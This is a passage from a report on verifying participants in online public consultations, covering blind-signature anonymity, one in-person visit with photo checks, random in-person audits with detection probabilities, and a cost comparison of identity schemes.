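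A blind signature prevents this. The verifying body publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d*, and keeping the remainder after division by *n*, gives back the original number. The participant's phone creates a random token *x* and a random blinding number *r*, and sends *H*(*x*) × *r*ᵉ, where *H* is a hash function. The verifying body checks the person's identity, raises this number to the power *d* and sends back the result, *H*(*x*)ᵈ × *r*. The phone divides by *r* to get *H*(*x*)ᵈ, a valid signature on a token the verifying body has never seen.

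The platform can check the signature with the public numbers, and it rejects reused tokens. Even if the two bodies pooled all their records, the tokens alone would not show which participant was which.

Other details can still identify participants. The organiser needs each person's age group, gender and region to weight the results, and a category may contain only one person, such as a farmer on Kinmen. Merging categories with fewer than about five members reduces this risk. Participants can use pseudonyms on screen. Payment should go through the verifying body, because a bank transfer reveals the participant's name.

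Video is the hardest part to reconcile with anonymity, since anyone who knows a participant can recognise their face and voice. An organiser could show participants' faces only to the staff doing the checks and let the group meet by audio alone, as in the Nepal trial. That would prevent recognition by sight, but the other nine members could no longer help to spot an avatar. Publishing summaries instead of recordings protects anonymity without that drawback.

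The organiser's choice also depends on the topic. In a consultation about labelling AI-generated pictures, few participants have anything to fear, so a simple identity check will do. In one about employer surveillance, the split between two bodies is probably worth the extra administration.

### One visit in person, then online sessions

An organiser can check participants in person without gathering them in a hotel for a weekend. It can invite people at random by post, ask each of them to visit a nearby library or town hall once, and hold the discussions online.

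At the visit, a staff member looks at the invitation letter and a document, or a statement from a professional if the participant has no document, and takes a photograph. If this costs $10 in staff time, $20 to compensate the participant for the trip, and $10 for the room and training, the total is $40 a seat, or $20,000 for 500 people. Including the letters, admission would cost $160 a seat.

Staff can also use the photographs to check that nobody takes part under more than one identity. Face recognition software can compare all 124,750 possible pairs among 500 photographs in seconds. If it wrongly matches one pair of different people in a million, there is about a 12% chance of at least one false match in the meeting, and staff can resolve a false match by phone. An operator like the suspect in Murcia could no longer use a different face for each identity, because he would have to show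 his own at every visit.

A participant can still go home and hand the laptop to somebody else, so staff should compare the face on the call with the photograph at times participants cannot predict. An attacker could respond with a face swap or avatar made to look like the person who attended the visit. But each false seat now needs a real accomplice with an invitation, so face-generating software gives the attacker little benefit. The organiser still has to deal with people who lend or sell their seats.

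The office visit excludes some people, such as residents of remote islands who live hours from the nearest office and disabled people who cannot easily leave home. Staff can visit them at home instead, which adds $2,500 if 5% of 500 participants need a visit at $100 each.

### In-person checks on a random part of the sample

If $20,000 is too much, the organiser can check a random selection of participants in person. Participants should know from the invitation onwards that anyone may be picked.

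If the organiser checks a share *a* of the seats, each fake seat has a 1 − *a* chance of going undetected. The chance that *m* fake seats all go undetected is therefore roughly (1 − *a*)ᵐ. With ten fake seats and 20% of seats checked, this is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

| Share of seats checked | One fake escapes | All ten fakes escape | All fifty fakes escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
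| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 0.001% |

The formula slightly overstates the chance that all ten fakes escape, because it treats each seat as a separate draw. If the organiser picks exactly 100 of 500 seats, the chance is 10.5% instead of 10.7%. The formula also depends on the checker recognising every fake. If the checker catches only 90% of the fakes checked, the chance that all ten escape rises to about 14%.

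An audit is much better at detecting a large attack than a small one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, the organiser has to check about 6% of the seats if there are fifty fakes, 26% if there are ten, and 95% if there is only one. This suits a consultation fairly well, because an attacker needs many seats to move the result very far, although a single persuasive speaker can still influence a room.

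The audit also lets the organiser put an upper bound on the number of fake participants. If it checks 100 of 500 seats in person and finds no fakes, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 14 seats were fake. Fourteen fakes would be 2.8% of the meeting, so the organiser could still trust a 60% majority but should be careful about a two-point shift. If it finds two fakes, the best estimate is ten in the whole meeting, but the true number could plausibly be as high as 35, so the organiser should check everybody before publishing.

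The main difficulty is that some genuine people, like all synthetic participants, will not come to the library. Suppose 10% of genuine participants miss the appointment. If the organiser selects 100 participants from a 500-seat meeting with ten fakes, they would expect about two fakes and ten genuine people to be missing. Treating every absence as proof of fraud would exclude five genuine people for each fake. Visiting all twelve at home, at $100 each, would settle most cases for $1,200. With $4,000 for the library checks, the audit would cost about $10 per seat, a quarter of the price of checking everyone.

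An audit before the discussion lets the organiser replace fakes before they influence anyone, but an attacker can bring in an avatar afterwards. An audit between the last session and publication covers everyone who took part, but by then the fakes have already spoken. Splitting the checks between the two dates would make it risky both to use an avatar from the start and to bring one in later. Somebody outside the organisation should draw the names, so that the organiser cannot steer the audit away from awkward cases.

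Audits complicate the anonymous design because the verifying body does not know which token belongs to a person who fails to appear. After the audit, it can solve this by giving everyone except those who failed a second blind token for the final survey. The platform then counts only surveys submitted with a second token, and neither body needs to connect a name to an answer.

### Costs and properties compared

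The prices in the table are for a meeting of 500 participants and depend on the assumptions above. "Partly" means that the scheme supports the property but leaves an easy way around it.

| Scheme | Presence | Uniqueness | Eligibility | Authorship | Money per seat | Who is left out, and what somebody learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted code | No | Partly, one seat per code | Partly, an address | No | $120 at a 5% reply rate | People without a stable address; organiser learns addresses |
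| Document and selfie | Partly, at the time of the check | Yes, if the check is sound | Yes, if the check is sound | No | $1.50 plus staff time | People without photo ID; supplier sees the document and face |
| EU wallet | No | Yes, if it gives each holder a fixed pseudonym | Yes, for facts such as age and residence | No | No established price | People without a wallet or smartphone; can disclose single facts |
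| Personhood credential | No | Yes, per issuer | No, without an invitation code | No | No established price | People who cannot enrol; platform learns no name |
| World ID on a call | Partly, when the check runs | Yes | No, without an invitation code | No | Travel to an Orb | Nearly everyone at present; the project processes iris data |
| Vouching | Partly, when the voucher met them | Weak | Only if vouchers know who was invited | No | A few minutes of staff time | People without connections; voucher learns of the consultation |
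| Whole meeting in person | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a check at the door | Slightly | About $500 more than online | Carers, shift workers, people who cannot travel; everyone sees faces |
| Posted code and one local visit | Yes, at the visit | Yes, with photographs | Yes | No | $160 | People far from an office, unless staff visit; verifying body holds photographs |
| In-person audit of 20% | For the seats checked | For the seats checked | For the seats checked | No | About $10 on top of other checks | Few, if staff follow up absences; verifying body learns who was checked |
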